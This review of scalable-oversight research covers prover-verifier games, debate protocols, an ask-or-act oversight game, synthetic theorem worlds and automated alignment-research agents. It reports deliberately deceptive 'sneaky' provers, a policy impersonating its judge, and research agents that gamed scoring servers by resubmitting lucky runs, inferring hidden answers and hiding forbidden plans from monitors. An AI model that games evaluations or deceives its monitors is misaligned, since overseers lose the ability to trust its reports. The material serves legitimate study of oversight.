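2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning against this verifier. Its prompt gives it one of two roles at random. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover should write incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
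3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models return to their original weights, and the next round begins.

A trick that works in one round therefore becomes a labelled example of a wrong solution in the next.

The reward in the second step depends on how the verifier scores a solution relative to other attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores at or below the average earns −1. A solution that scores above the average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses the difference if it does not. The scores below are invented.

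| Solution | Verifier's score minus the average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong and convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover earns no extra reward for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing, which probably explains part of the accuracy lost in this training. This reward rule also departs from the theory, which requires any solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than any that does not. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward closer to the theory, but with that reward the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

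### A verifier that becomes harder to fool

With the main reward, the verifier became more robust. Kirchner and colleagues tested it by training separate sneaky provers to attack it. After the initial round, none of these provers got past a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. When the verifier had only a thousandth of the prover's compute, some provers could still exploit it until round 4.

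The method did not work with the smallest and largest verifiers. With the smallest, training was unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. The largest, which was the same size as the prover, did not get more robust from round to round, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of such a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poor training settings caused both failures.

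The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. In a problem from a late round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution calculates 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The later steps follow correctly from this error, and the solution concludes that each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

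Another version of the experiment is closer to ordinary training against a judge. The prover had no assigned role and was trained to maximise the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. The researchers then added solutions from the whole run to the verifier's training data and started again. In later rounds, accuracy generally took longer to fall this far, and with some verifiers it did not do so within the full 8,000 steps. Retraining a judge on the solutions that fooled it can therefore delay reward hacking, at least when known answers make it possible to identify those solutions.

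### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues used a small verifier as a substitute for a person, so they also tested whether people found the solutions easier to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct and collected nearly 16,000 judgements.

For comparison, OpenAI also trained a prover only to reach the right answer. Its solutions got longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though still mostly correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors judging heavily optimised solutions as less optimised ones. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these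 solutions about as well as the ones the model had written before training.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge is less certain. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their accuracy. In the main test, most of the contractors could presumably have solved a grade-school problem themselves in a few minutes, so the time limit simulates only a supervisor who is short of time, not one who lacks the skill to solve the problem.

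The solutions were easier to check, but fewer of them were correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI describes the result as half of the possible improvement, which implies that the model started at about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They think their experiment may overstate it, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it to a weak reader in the same text.

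### Letting the verifier ask questions

In these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier then decides. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this is a serious restriction. If the verifier may never accept a false claim, the game can settle only questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. To settle questions outside NP, the verifier has to question the prover and tolerate a small risk of error.

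The theorem of Anil and colleagues no longer holds once such errors are possible. Hammond and Adam-Day construct a game in which a valid proof system exists but is not the equilibrium. One true claim is so common in this game that the verifier does best on average by accepting nearly everything, including false claims.

Their solution is to score both players on the verifier's worst case instead of its average:

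verifier's loss = W₁ + W₀

prover's loss = W₁ − W₀

W₁ is the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim, and W₀ is its highest error rate on any false claim. The verifier's loss is lower when both rates are lower, while the prover's loss is lower when the verifier accepts a claim, whether true or false. With these losses, and with the verifier choosing its strategy first, a strategy pair is an approximate equilibrium exactly when it is a valid proof system. But nobody can measure the worst case over all possible inputs from a limited sample, and the experiments used more ordinary training methods.

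Hammond and Adam-Day add several protocols. In one, the verifier questions a single prover over several rounds. In another, it cross-examines two provers that cannot communicate with each other during the questioning. Each protocol also has a zero-knowledge version, which aims to reveal nothing to the verifier except the answer. To test this, another weak model is given only the answer and tries to produce the same kind of conversation without talking to the prover. If it succeeds, the prover has revealed nothing else. Zero-knowledge versions could prevent others from copying a model's abilities by questioning it.

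Hammond and Adam-Day first tested whether a verifier could learn to tell if two graphs, each with about ten points joined by lines, were the same apart from the labels of the points. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. With several rounds of questions, the verifier learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, but the other protocols brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this largely to the task, since this strategy is impossible if the verifier cannot ask questions and harder to learn with two provers.

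The second experiment used 4,877 programming problems. Each came with a correct program and a copy in which GPT-4o-mini had hidden a bug, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned both models on the conversations in which they had earned a reward. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The two question-and-answer protocols gained the most, around 11%, and the protocol with two separate provers had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

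Debate did less well because the verifier rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that it is easier to argue that a program has one bug than that it has none. The training method made this worse by keeping only the conversations in which the verifier was right, so a verifier that rarely accepted programs had few correct acceptances to learn from.

To correct this, they first replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in 80% of the conversations, then gradually reduced that share. Every protocol then had fewer programs that the verifier always got wrong. But the change also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate, while its effect on the protocols' average accuracy was mixed. Part of the original 11% gain may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

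### Separating the answer from its explanation

Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a weak verifier can check, and it must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing solution that reaches a different answer. The verifier trains on the output of both translators.

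This requires a different definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to be right about every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution when it is correct. Under Kim and Lee's definition, a system can be checkable and still make mistakes.

The solver and translators started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the verifier started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 grade-school math problems.

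| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator followed the instruction to keep the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it is hardly surprising that accuracy stayed the same. Kim and Lee report that the texts became shorter and better organised, but they did not test whether people found the explanations easier to check.

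One of their examples shows why a shorter solution is not always better. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator states that 42 books went out yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the final addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to work out the missing step.

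The comparison with the older game is also uncertain. The baseline scored 22.3%, a much larger gap below the solver than Kirchner and colleagues found. Kim and Lee changed the reward, the training algorithm and the verifier's loss, and they gave the sneaky prover the true answer. They also suggest that the baseline may have scored low because its prover had to write its proof without first reasoning in a separate draft, while the translator could start from the solver's finished work. Some of the difference may come from the extra reasoning rather than the separation of roles.

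The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. In the theoretical version of the game, the separation also means that the translator has to present the solver's wrong answers as convincingly as it can, just as the sneaky translator does. Only the verifier can then prevent them from misleading anyone. But the separation lets the solver keep reasoning in whatever way works best. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division of labour, partly because training a model's reasoning to look convincing might teach the model to hide its intentions.

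### Tasks without an answer key

All these games use ground-truth labels to train the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also use them to decide whether a solution fits the prover's role, as do Kim and Lee. By contrast, in the main debate runs of Google DeepMind's 2026 mathematics experiment, the generator's reward came only from the judge's votes.

The legibility tax suggests that training directly on the answer key will often give better accuracy than the game. But the game can produce explanations for people who do not have the key, and a verifier trained against deliberate deception. Its labels, however, cover only the final answer, not the reasoning.

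The training loop seems to need an answer key. Suppose a prover finds a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. The verifier can learn from this mistake only if a person or model labels the solution as wrong. If the labeler is fooled in the same way, the verifier will learn to score such solutions even higher.

Planting errors, as Hammond and Adam-Day did, partly solves this problem. To train a verifier to check the coding agent's 30,000-line change to the payment system, engineers could hide bugs in older code that has run reliably for years. They would know where the bugs were without understanding the agent's new design. However, the verifier might then learn to find planted bugs but miss the kinds of mistakes that a stronger model makes on its own.

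Kirchner and colleagues propose two other approaches. A verifier might learn to check solutions in subjects with known answers and apply the same skill elsewhere, or training could replace the labels with other signals, such as whether several solutions agree. Agreement is a risky substitute, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will produce solutions that agree. Their human test offers little evidence about transfer between subjects, since the contractors judged the same kind of mathematics problem that the verifier had trained on. A more direct test would train the verifier on mathematics and then let a sneaky prover attack it on programming tasks, using the correct answers to those tasks only for scoring.

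## Small artificial environments in which agents learn to oversee and be overseen

The designer of an artificial environment decides what is true in it, so the answer key cannot be wrong. Experiments with language models depend on answer keys that other people wrote, some of which are wrong, as Elasky and colleagues found with their Python tasks. Small agents also train quickly. Guan and Hou's largest model took days to train, whereas dozens of training runs in AgoraForge, an artificial world of theorems, could finish in minutes. At that speed, researchers can change one rule at a time and repeat the experiment. They can also train until the agents stop changing and compare the result with the equilibrium that theory predicts.

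Small environments are limited because agents can do only what the designer allowed. An agent that can only choose between two buttons cannot learn to impersonate the judge, which the policy in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment learned to do. These environments also leave out most of a weak judge's flaws, such as a preference for long or confident text. Because these conditions are favourable, a protocol that fails under them will probably fail in more realistic settings too, but success is fairly weak evidence that it will work there.

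### Acting or asking

Overman and Bayati begin with a trained agent with fixed weights. At every step, the agent proposes an action. An AI player then chooses whether to act on the proposal or ask about it, and a human player simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the AI player asks and the human player oversees, the overseer can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

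An overseer who is watching therefore cannot stop an agent that decides to act. The game is designed this way to model settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. It extends the off-switch game of 2017, in which a robot decides once whether to let a person switch it off, and defers because it is unsure what the person wants. In the newer game, the agent uses the rewards it receives over many steps to learn when to defer.

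Formally, this is a Markov game, which consists of a set of players, a set of situations called states, the actions open to each player, a reward for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state once everyone has acted. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A player's policy π determines what it does in each state, and its value V is its expected total discounted reward.

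A Markov game is a potential game if a single function Φ tracks every player's incentives. Whenever player i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ and the others keep theirs, written π₋ᵢ,

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Each player's value is then Φ plus a remainder that the player's own policy cannot affect. The main theorem follows from this. If the agent gains by acting where it used to ask, Φ must rise by the same amount. The human's value changes by that rise plus any change in the human's remainder, so the human cannot lose as long as that remainder does not fall. Overman and Bayati call this condition on the remainder the ask-burden assumption. The theorem needs it as well as the potential-game condition, though the paper's abstract mentions only the latter.

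A game with one state can show this. Suppose the proposed action does damage that carries a penalty of 10, while asking and overseeing carry a penalty of 1 each. In the first version, all of these penalties apply to both players. In the second, the agent also receives a private bonus of 12 whenever its proposed action goes ahead. Each pair lists the agent's reward first.

| | Shared: human trusts | Shared: human oversees | Bonus: human trusts | Bonus: human oversees |
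|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −10, −10 | −11, −11 | 2, −10 | 1, −11 |
| Agent asks | −11, −11 | −2, −2 | 1, −11 | −2, −2 |

In the shared version, when the human is watching, the agent and the human would each lose 9 if the agent acted instead of asking. With the bonus, the agent would gain 3 by acting instead of asking, while the human would still lose 9. The agent now prefers to act whatever the human does, so the human may as well stop watching and avoid the payoff lost by watching.

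The bonus breaks the potential condition. We can check this by going round the four cells of either version, changing one player's choice at a time, and adding up the change in payoff to the player who switches at each step. In a potential game the total is zero, because Φ returns to its starting value. Starting from the top left, with the agent switching first, the total is −1 + 9 − 9 + 1 = 0 in the shared version and −1 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 12 in the version with the bonus.

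The ask-burden assumption can fail even in a potential game. Suppose the proposed action is harmless, costs are shared, and the human gains 3 from every question because it keeps her informed. This is still a potential game because her own choice does not affect that gain. But when the agent stops asking, each of them saves 1 and she loses the 3, so she is 2 worse off.

How much the theorem adds depends on how a designer meets its conditions. The simplest way is to give both players the same reward, so that anything that benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards, in which the overseer can only permit an action or shut the system down. They assume in this version that the human values the outcome of the proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. This excludes the case that people worry about most, where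 the agent values an outcome much more than its overseer does.

The guarantee also assumes that the human's behaviour stays fixed. In the shared version of the table, the agent acting and the human trusting is an equilibrium that gives both −10, although both would get −2 if the agent asked and the human oversaw. Asking lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and prevents damage of 10 only if the human is overseeing, so the agent gains from asking only if the human oversees more than a tenth of the time. Overman and Bayati prove that among the joint policies that never do anything unsafe, there is one that needs the least oversight and from which neither player can gain by safely changing its own policy. They do not prove that learning will find it. The convergence theorem for potential games guarantees that learning reaches an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be the worse one.

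### What the two learners did

In their simulations the learners did find it. The first simulation uses a 10-by-12 grid called Lavaland. The base agent learned to reach a goal along dirt paths and was then frozen. The researchers put lava across the paths in three places, and the frozen agent would walk through all three. The overseer, a small learned policy rather than a person, can see the lava but does not know the way to the goal, so its correction is a random safe step. Both players lose 50 when the agent steps into lava, 0.1 when it asks and 0.1 when the overseer oversees.

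Violations fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 of 5,000 training iterations. At first, the agent asked on about half of its steps and the overseer watched on about half. Both rates later fell to 28.2%. Even random corrections were enough, because a step onto the grass often opened a safe route that the base agent could follow.

Overman and Bayati then gave the players different penalties, 0.05 for the agent to ask and 0.5 for the overseer to watch. The agent asked on about 40% of steps and the overseer watched on about 32%, so on at least 8% of steps the agent asked while the overseer wasn't watching. There were still no violations. A relaxed version of the theorem covers this case and limits the human's loss from one switch to 4κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the largest private part of any reward. With κ = 0.5 and the base agent's discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 200, equivalent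 to the loss from four steps into lava, so the guarantee does little to explain the absence of violations.

The second simulation uses language models. Claude Opus 4.5 turned 144 scenarios about AI assistants with software tools into small maps of states, with probabilities and penalties for things going wrong. In one, a user asks the assistant to give smart-lock access to everyone invited to a party "tonight starting from 8 PM". The assistant could let in the wrong people or give guests permanent access, since the user gave no end time. Always acting without asking earns −32 on average, asking and overseeing at every step earns −18, and asking and overseeing only at the two risky points earns 21.

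Two separately trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played the agent and its human overseer, each answering with one word per step. On 30 scenarios kept out of training, the agent asked and the overseer watched at about 99% of risky points. At safe points, the agent asked 3.9% of the time and the overseer watched 2.7% of the time.

When training began, the models already asked and oversaw at about 85% of risky points, probably because their prompts told them to do so when a task was risky or ambiguous. Training mainly taught them to stop asking at safe points, where the rates started at 40% to 50%. These starting rates were also far above the level at which asking becomes worthwhile, so neither simulation tested whether players that habitually acted and trusted could learn to ask and oversee. In both simulations, overseeing a dangerous action always made that step safe, so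 the overseer had to learn when to look but never had to judge whether the action was wrong.

### An artificial world of theorems

AgoraForge is part of a proposal called synthetic scalable oversight. Its developers imagine a laboratory that wants to train a system to do advanced alignment research but cannot tell when the research is right. The laboratory decides to have several models criticise one another's work, and must choose the rules. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that experiments designed around debate do not generalise to other protocols. AgoraForge's developers propose to compare protocols in invented worlds, which can be far larger than any problem that people can check.

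The environment built so far simulates mathematical collaboration, without any debate. It is a network of theorems, each true or false from the start, though the agents cannot see which. A link between two theorems indicates how much a proof of one would help to prove the other. Some theorems are targets that the agents should prove or disprove as quickly as possible.

Each agent has a private library and shares a public one, and sees only a few theorems at a time. It can try to prove a statement, conjecture a new one, or estimate whether a statement is true and what might help to prove it. It can also publish its results and send signals to the others. The agents never read or write mathematics. The simulation looks up the links in the network and determines whether an attempt succeeds, so the neural networks can be small, with fewer than 10,000 parameters in total.

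The developers wanted to know which reward rule leads agents to solve the most targets. A team reward goes to every agent when any agent solves a target, so the agent that supplied a useful lemma gets no special credit. A bounty on every proof encourages agents to prove trivial statements. A prediction market lets agents bet on results.

The developers used a search program to design a reward rule instead of relying on rules like these. Each candidate rule was a network with fewer than 500 parameters. It received the agents' signals and information about who proved what, kept a running record for each agent and theorem, and assigned rewards. For each candidate, the program trained a fresh set of agents and counted the targets they solved, giving more weight to early solutions. After about 4,000 candidates, the best rule beat the team reward, the prediction market and the bounty.

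This shows that the search works, but a rule chosen as the best of 4,000 has an advantage over three that people wrote by hand. The developers also say that the winning rule may be hard to interpret, which is a drawback in a rule meant to keep other systems honest. The reward for solving a target was also always available, because the simulation could detect every solution, as a proof checker can in real mathematics, and only the credit for intermediate work was uncertain.

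### Criticism in place of a known answer

The developers offer designs but no results for questions that a proof checker can't settle. In the simplest design, each claim that could come up in a debate is a point in a network, and the links describe how the judge thinks the claims bear on each other. Two debaters who know the whole network take turns revealing claims. The judge then calculates the probability of the disputed claim from only the revealed part of the network, and this probability determines the debaters' rewards.

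Suppose the judge starts at even odds that the answer is correct. One available claim multiplies those odds by 4, and two others each divide them by 3. If the debate ends after the first claim and one reply, the odds are 4 to 3 and the judge gives the answer a probability of 57%. With all three claims, the odds would be 4 to 9, or 31%. The developers treat 31% as the truth and would score a debate by how close the judge's final probability comes to it.

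A more elaborate design adds signals between the debaters, such as a probability for a claim or a request that the judge examine it. The judge can rule on only a limited number of claims. A small network rewards the debaters based on their signals and the judge's rulings, without access to the true answers, and another network converts the final record into a probability. The search program uses the true answers to select the rules whose final probabilities come closest to them, but these answers play no part in training the debaters. A laboratory could then, in principle, use the same rules on questions without known answers.

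In a third design, the agents predict the results of expensive experiments. They can argue and, if the rules include a budget for it, run cheaper experiments. The expensive experiments are run later, and their results show who was right.

The first two designs define truth as whatever the judge would conclude after hearing everything. This is convenient, but it means a judge can be uninformed but never biased. A judge that always favoured confident text would be right by definition. The debaters know every argument, so they also cannot run into the obfuscated argument problem, although the developers suggest that later versions could make some arguments hard to think of.

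### From toy agents to language models

The claim that rules found this way would also work for language models rests on analogy. The developers have not yet connected their trained agents to real models, even in mathematics. They expect the method to carry over to informal questions, and say the most important next step is a synthetic debate in which protocols rank in the same order as in natural-language experiments. That order may not be stable, because debate's lead over consultancy in Elasky and colleagues' experiments depended on the models. A synthetic world would have to reproduce that dependence too.

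The developers consider the shape of the network the hardest part to get right. In theirs, a few theorems have very many links, as in citation networks. Libraries of real proofs are a poor guide to that shape because mathematicians record only results worth keeping, and a network without useless theorems would make the bounty on every proof look like a sensible rule.

Other groups are trying similar reward rules on language models. In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban had coding agents translate algebraic topology into machine-checkable form in a simulated marketplace, where agents propose lemmas, attach bounties to them and compete to prove them. In *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, Constantine, Pan and Ganesh report preliminary tests of whether selection by profit and loss produces more profitable groups of agents. But profit may be a poor measure of mathematical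 progress if agents can earn it in other ways.

One such way is to exploit flaws in the proof-checking software. *Agora* (Ahuja, 2025) announced a market where agents and people trade in contributions to a shared library of proofs. A commenter replied that he could probably write code in a day that "proved" a theorem using known weaknesses in the software. Another recalled that someone had once collected a bitcoin from an earlier proof market through a bug in its checker. Ahuja agreed that the security was flimsy and suggested paying agents to catch such cheats. This cannot happen in AgoraForge, because the simulation itself decides whether a proof has succeeded.

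### An overseer who pays to look and can be wrong

The Oversight Game studies when to use scarce human attention. It would help the engineer at the bank decide which of the agent's four changes to open, assuming she will recognise a dangerous one when she sees it. The synthetic debates explore how agents' criticism of one another could replace a reward that nobody can calculate. They would help to decide which claims about a change to show her, assuming she will read a fixed number of them.

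Neither combines a penalty for watching with an overseer who can be misled, and the combination can change what the players learn. Suppose the overseer in the shared payoff table recognises only some dangerous actions. Watching still subtracts 1 from the payoff but now prevents a loss of 10 only part of the time. If she recognises fewer than one in ten, watching subtracts more than it saves on average, even when the agent always asks. The agent would then learn to act without asking and the overseer would learn to trust it without watching, although the action is as harmful as before.

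## Weak teachers, strong students and AI agents that research the problem

Debate and prover-verifier games try to improve the judge's verdicts, whereas weak-to-strong generalisation trains a stronger model on a weak supervisor's verdicts, mistakes included, and relies on it to learn more than the supervisor knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using three models for each task. A small model, the teacher, learns the task from correct answers and then labels new examples. A larger model, the student, learns only from those labels. A second copy of the larger model learns from the correct answers, to show what the student could have achieved. The performance gap recovered measures how far the student gets from the teacher's performance (the baseline) towards the second copy's (the ceiling).

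The student may do better than its teacher because it already has the ability it needs. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal sense of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to draw out that knowledge. But the student may instead learn to predict what the teacher would say.

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 200 wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, a student that judges every review correctly matches 80% of the labels, and no simple rule does much better. Now suppose 150 of the errors are on sarcastic reviews, because the teacher takes all sarcasm literally. A student that makes only this mistake matches 95% of the labels, while one that judges every review correctly still matches only 80%. Training rewards matching the labels, so it pushes the student towards the teacher's mistake.

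### The first results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students recovered only about 10% when they predicted which of several ChatGPT replies people would prefer. This task is the closest of the three to actual oversight, because reward models in RLHF are trained to make the same prediction.

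They then changed the training objective to strengthen the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, median recovery on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change slightly hurt smaller students, and no method they tried worked consistently on every kind of task.

The students copied some of their teachers' errors, though larger students copied fewer. On the reply preferences, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point requires the correct answers. Consistent with these results, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical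 limits on the student's error that depend on the teacher's quality and the training objective, and it finds that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising a superhuman model could be harder. Such a model will probably have learned a great deal about how people behave, which would make a human supervisor easier to imitate than a small language model is. Also, GPT-4's training data included many examples of people doing these tasks well, but nobody has written down examples of superhuman work.

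### Nine agents on one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The student had to learn which of two chat replies is better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

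Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated workspace where it could train models and analyse the results. It posted its findings to a forum that all nine could read and uploaded its code to a common store, so any agent could build on another's work. The researchers gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of some training examples. Without these starting points, the agents soon concentrated on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow also made the agents less effective, because it kept them from testing an uncertain idea with a small experiment before committing to a full training run.

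One of their methods, which scored 0.78, treats the teacher's label as unreliable evidence. Suppose the student, before any training, gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one, the odds in favour of A become

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 2.7

or about 73%. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from features such as its confidence and how steady the student's own opinion is across different prompts. The student trains on the corrected probabilities, and its new predictions then help to correct the labels again. This fits the idea that the student already has the ability. It also means that the method has little to work with when the student's own opinion is poor.

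The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to other tasks, retuning only the methods' settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 in judging code. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code, where the untrained student's predictions were much weaker.

Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the improvement of half a point was not statistically significant. They suspect that they drew out too little of what the model knew, because making it answer with a single letter left its preferences too weak to correct the labels. (Anthropic's summary calls the label-correcting method the agents' most effective, but another one scored 0.93.) One failed trial does not show that such methods cannot work on large models,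 but the agents had searched for whatever worked with two particular small models, and Anthropic warns that their methods may depend on peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

### Scores without solutions

The researchers had removed the correct answers from the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server, which returned the share of the gap recovered. Agents could submit as often as they liked, which weakened this protection. Some trained the same model many times with different random starting values, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others worked out hidden answers from changes in the score between submissions.

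Agents also cheated in ways that did not involve the server. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, although the point was to find out what a student could learn from the teacher's labels. Agents also found that they could group solutions by the model that wrote them and that some groups contained more correct solutions than others.

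Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was about ten over hundreds of hours of work, and a cap that low would also have left the agents with little feedback for honest research.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose among methods. The 0.97 may therefore partly reflect selection, and the results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the best method works. New questions alone do not solve the problem, because shortcuts on the mathematics and coding tasks also worked on the harder or differently sourced questions that the researchers set aside to catch them. Wen and colleagues recommend testing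 the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Ten known failures

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed had about 30 minutes to train the model.

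Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so that an agent could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark, 0.6 on a second and nothing on a third would score 0, where an ordinary average would give 0.5.

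The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that each failure also had a hidden benchmark. Before training, they had to write a short paper explaining their method. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden data, and another monitor checked that the code matched the paper. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison made using Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving.

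The safety checks limited the methods' side effects but did not rule them out. In an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues report that the selected methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases. In five cases, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. All of these methods passed the capability check because it could not reliably detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points.

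For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. On all seven, the agents' best method did better than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could learn from every score.

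The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and choosing the top score favours methods that scored well by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the highest score would typically be eight points too high. Chen and colleagues conclude that people could choose the benchmarks, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine what the agents find.

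Starting an agent from one of the human ideas made no difference to its final performance, and neither did giving five agents five different human ideas. In April, by contrast, separate starting points helped a great deal. The difference may be that the August agents all began with a survey of earlier research, which already gave them enough ideas. Sharing results seemed to help. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although they ran each version only once.

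Cheating was rarer than the April study might suggest, with monitors flagging 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In other cases, agents had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix. However, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the flagged cases, so any blind spot it shares with the agents would make the count too low. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tests how well language models can find cheating in the records of automated research.

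In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already had some alignment training. The same audit had also guided the search, so the gap could be larger than seven points on a test that nobody had optimised for.

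### Research without a score

In both studies, people supervised the agents mainly through benchmark scores. They chose the benchmarks, hid the answers and used the scores to select a few methods worth examining. But a laboratory also has to make decisions that have no answer key, such as whether anything learned from an experiment on a small model applies to a large one, or whether its evidence as a whole justifies releasing a new system.

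*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. The paper's main example is estimating the probability that the next AI system is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Testing this directly by giving the system an opportunity to do serious harm would be unsafe, so the estimate has to combine many indirect results.

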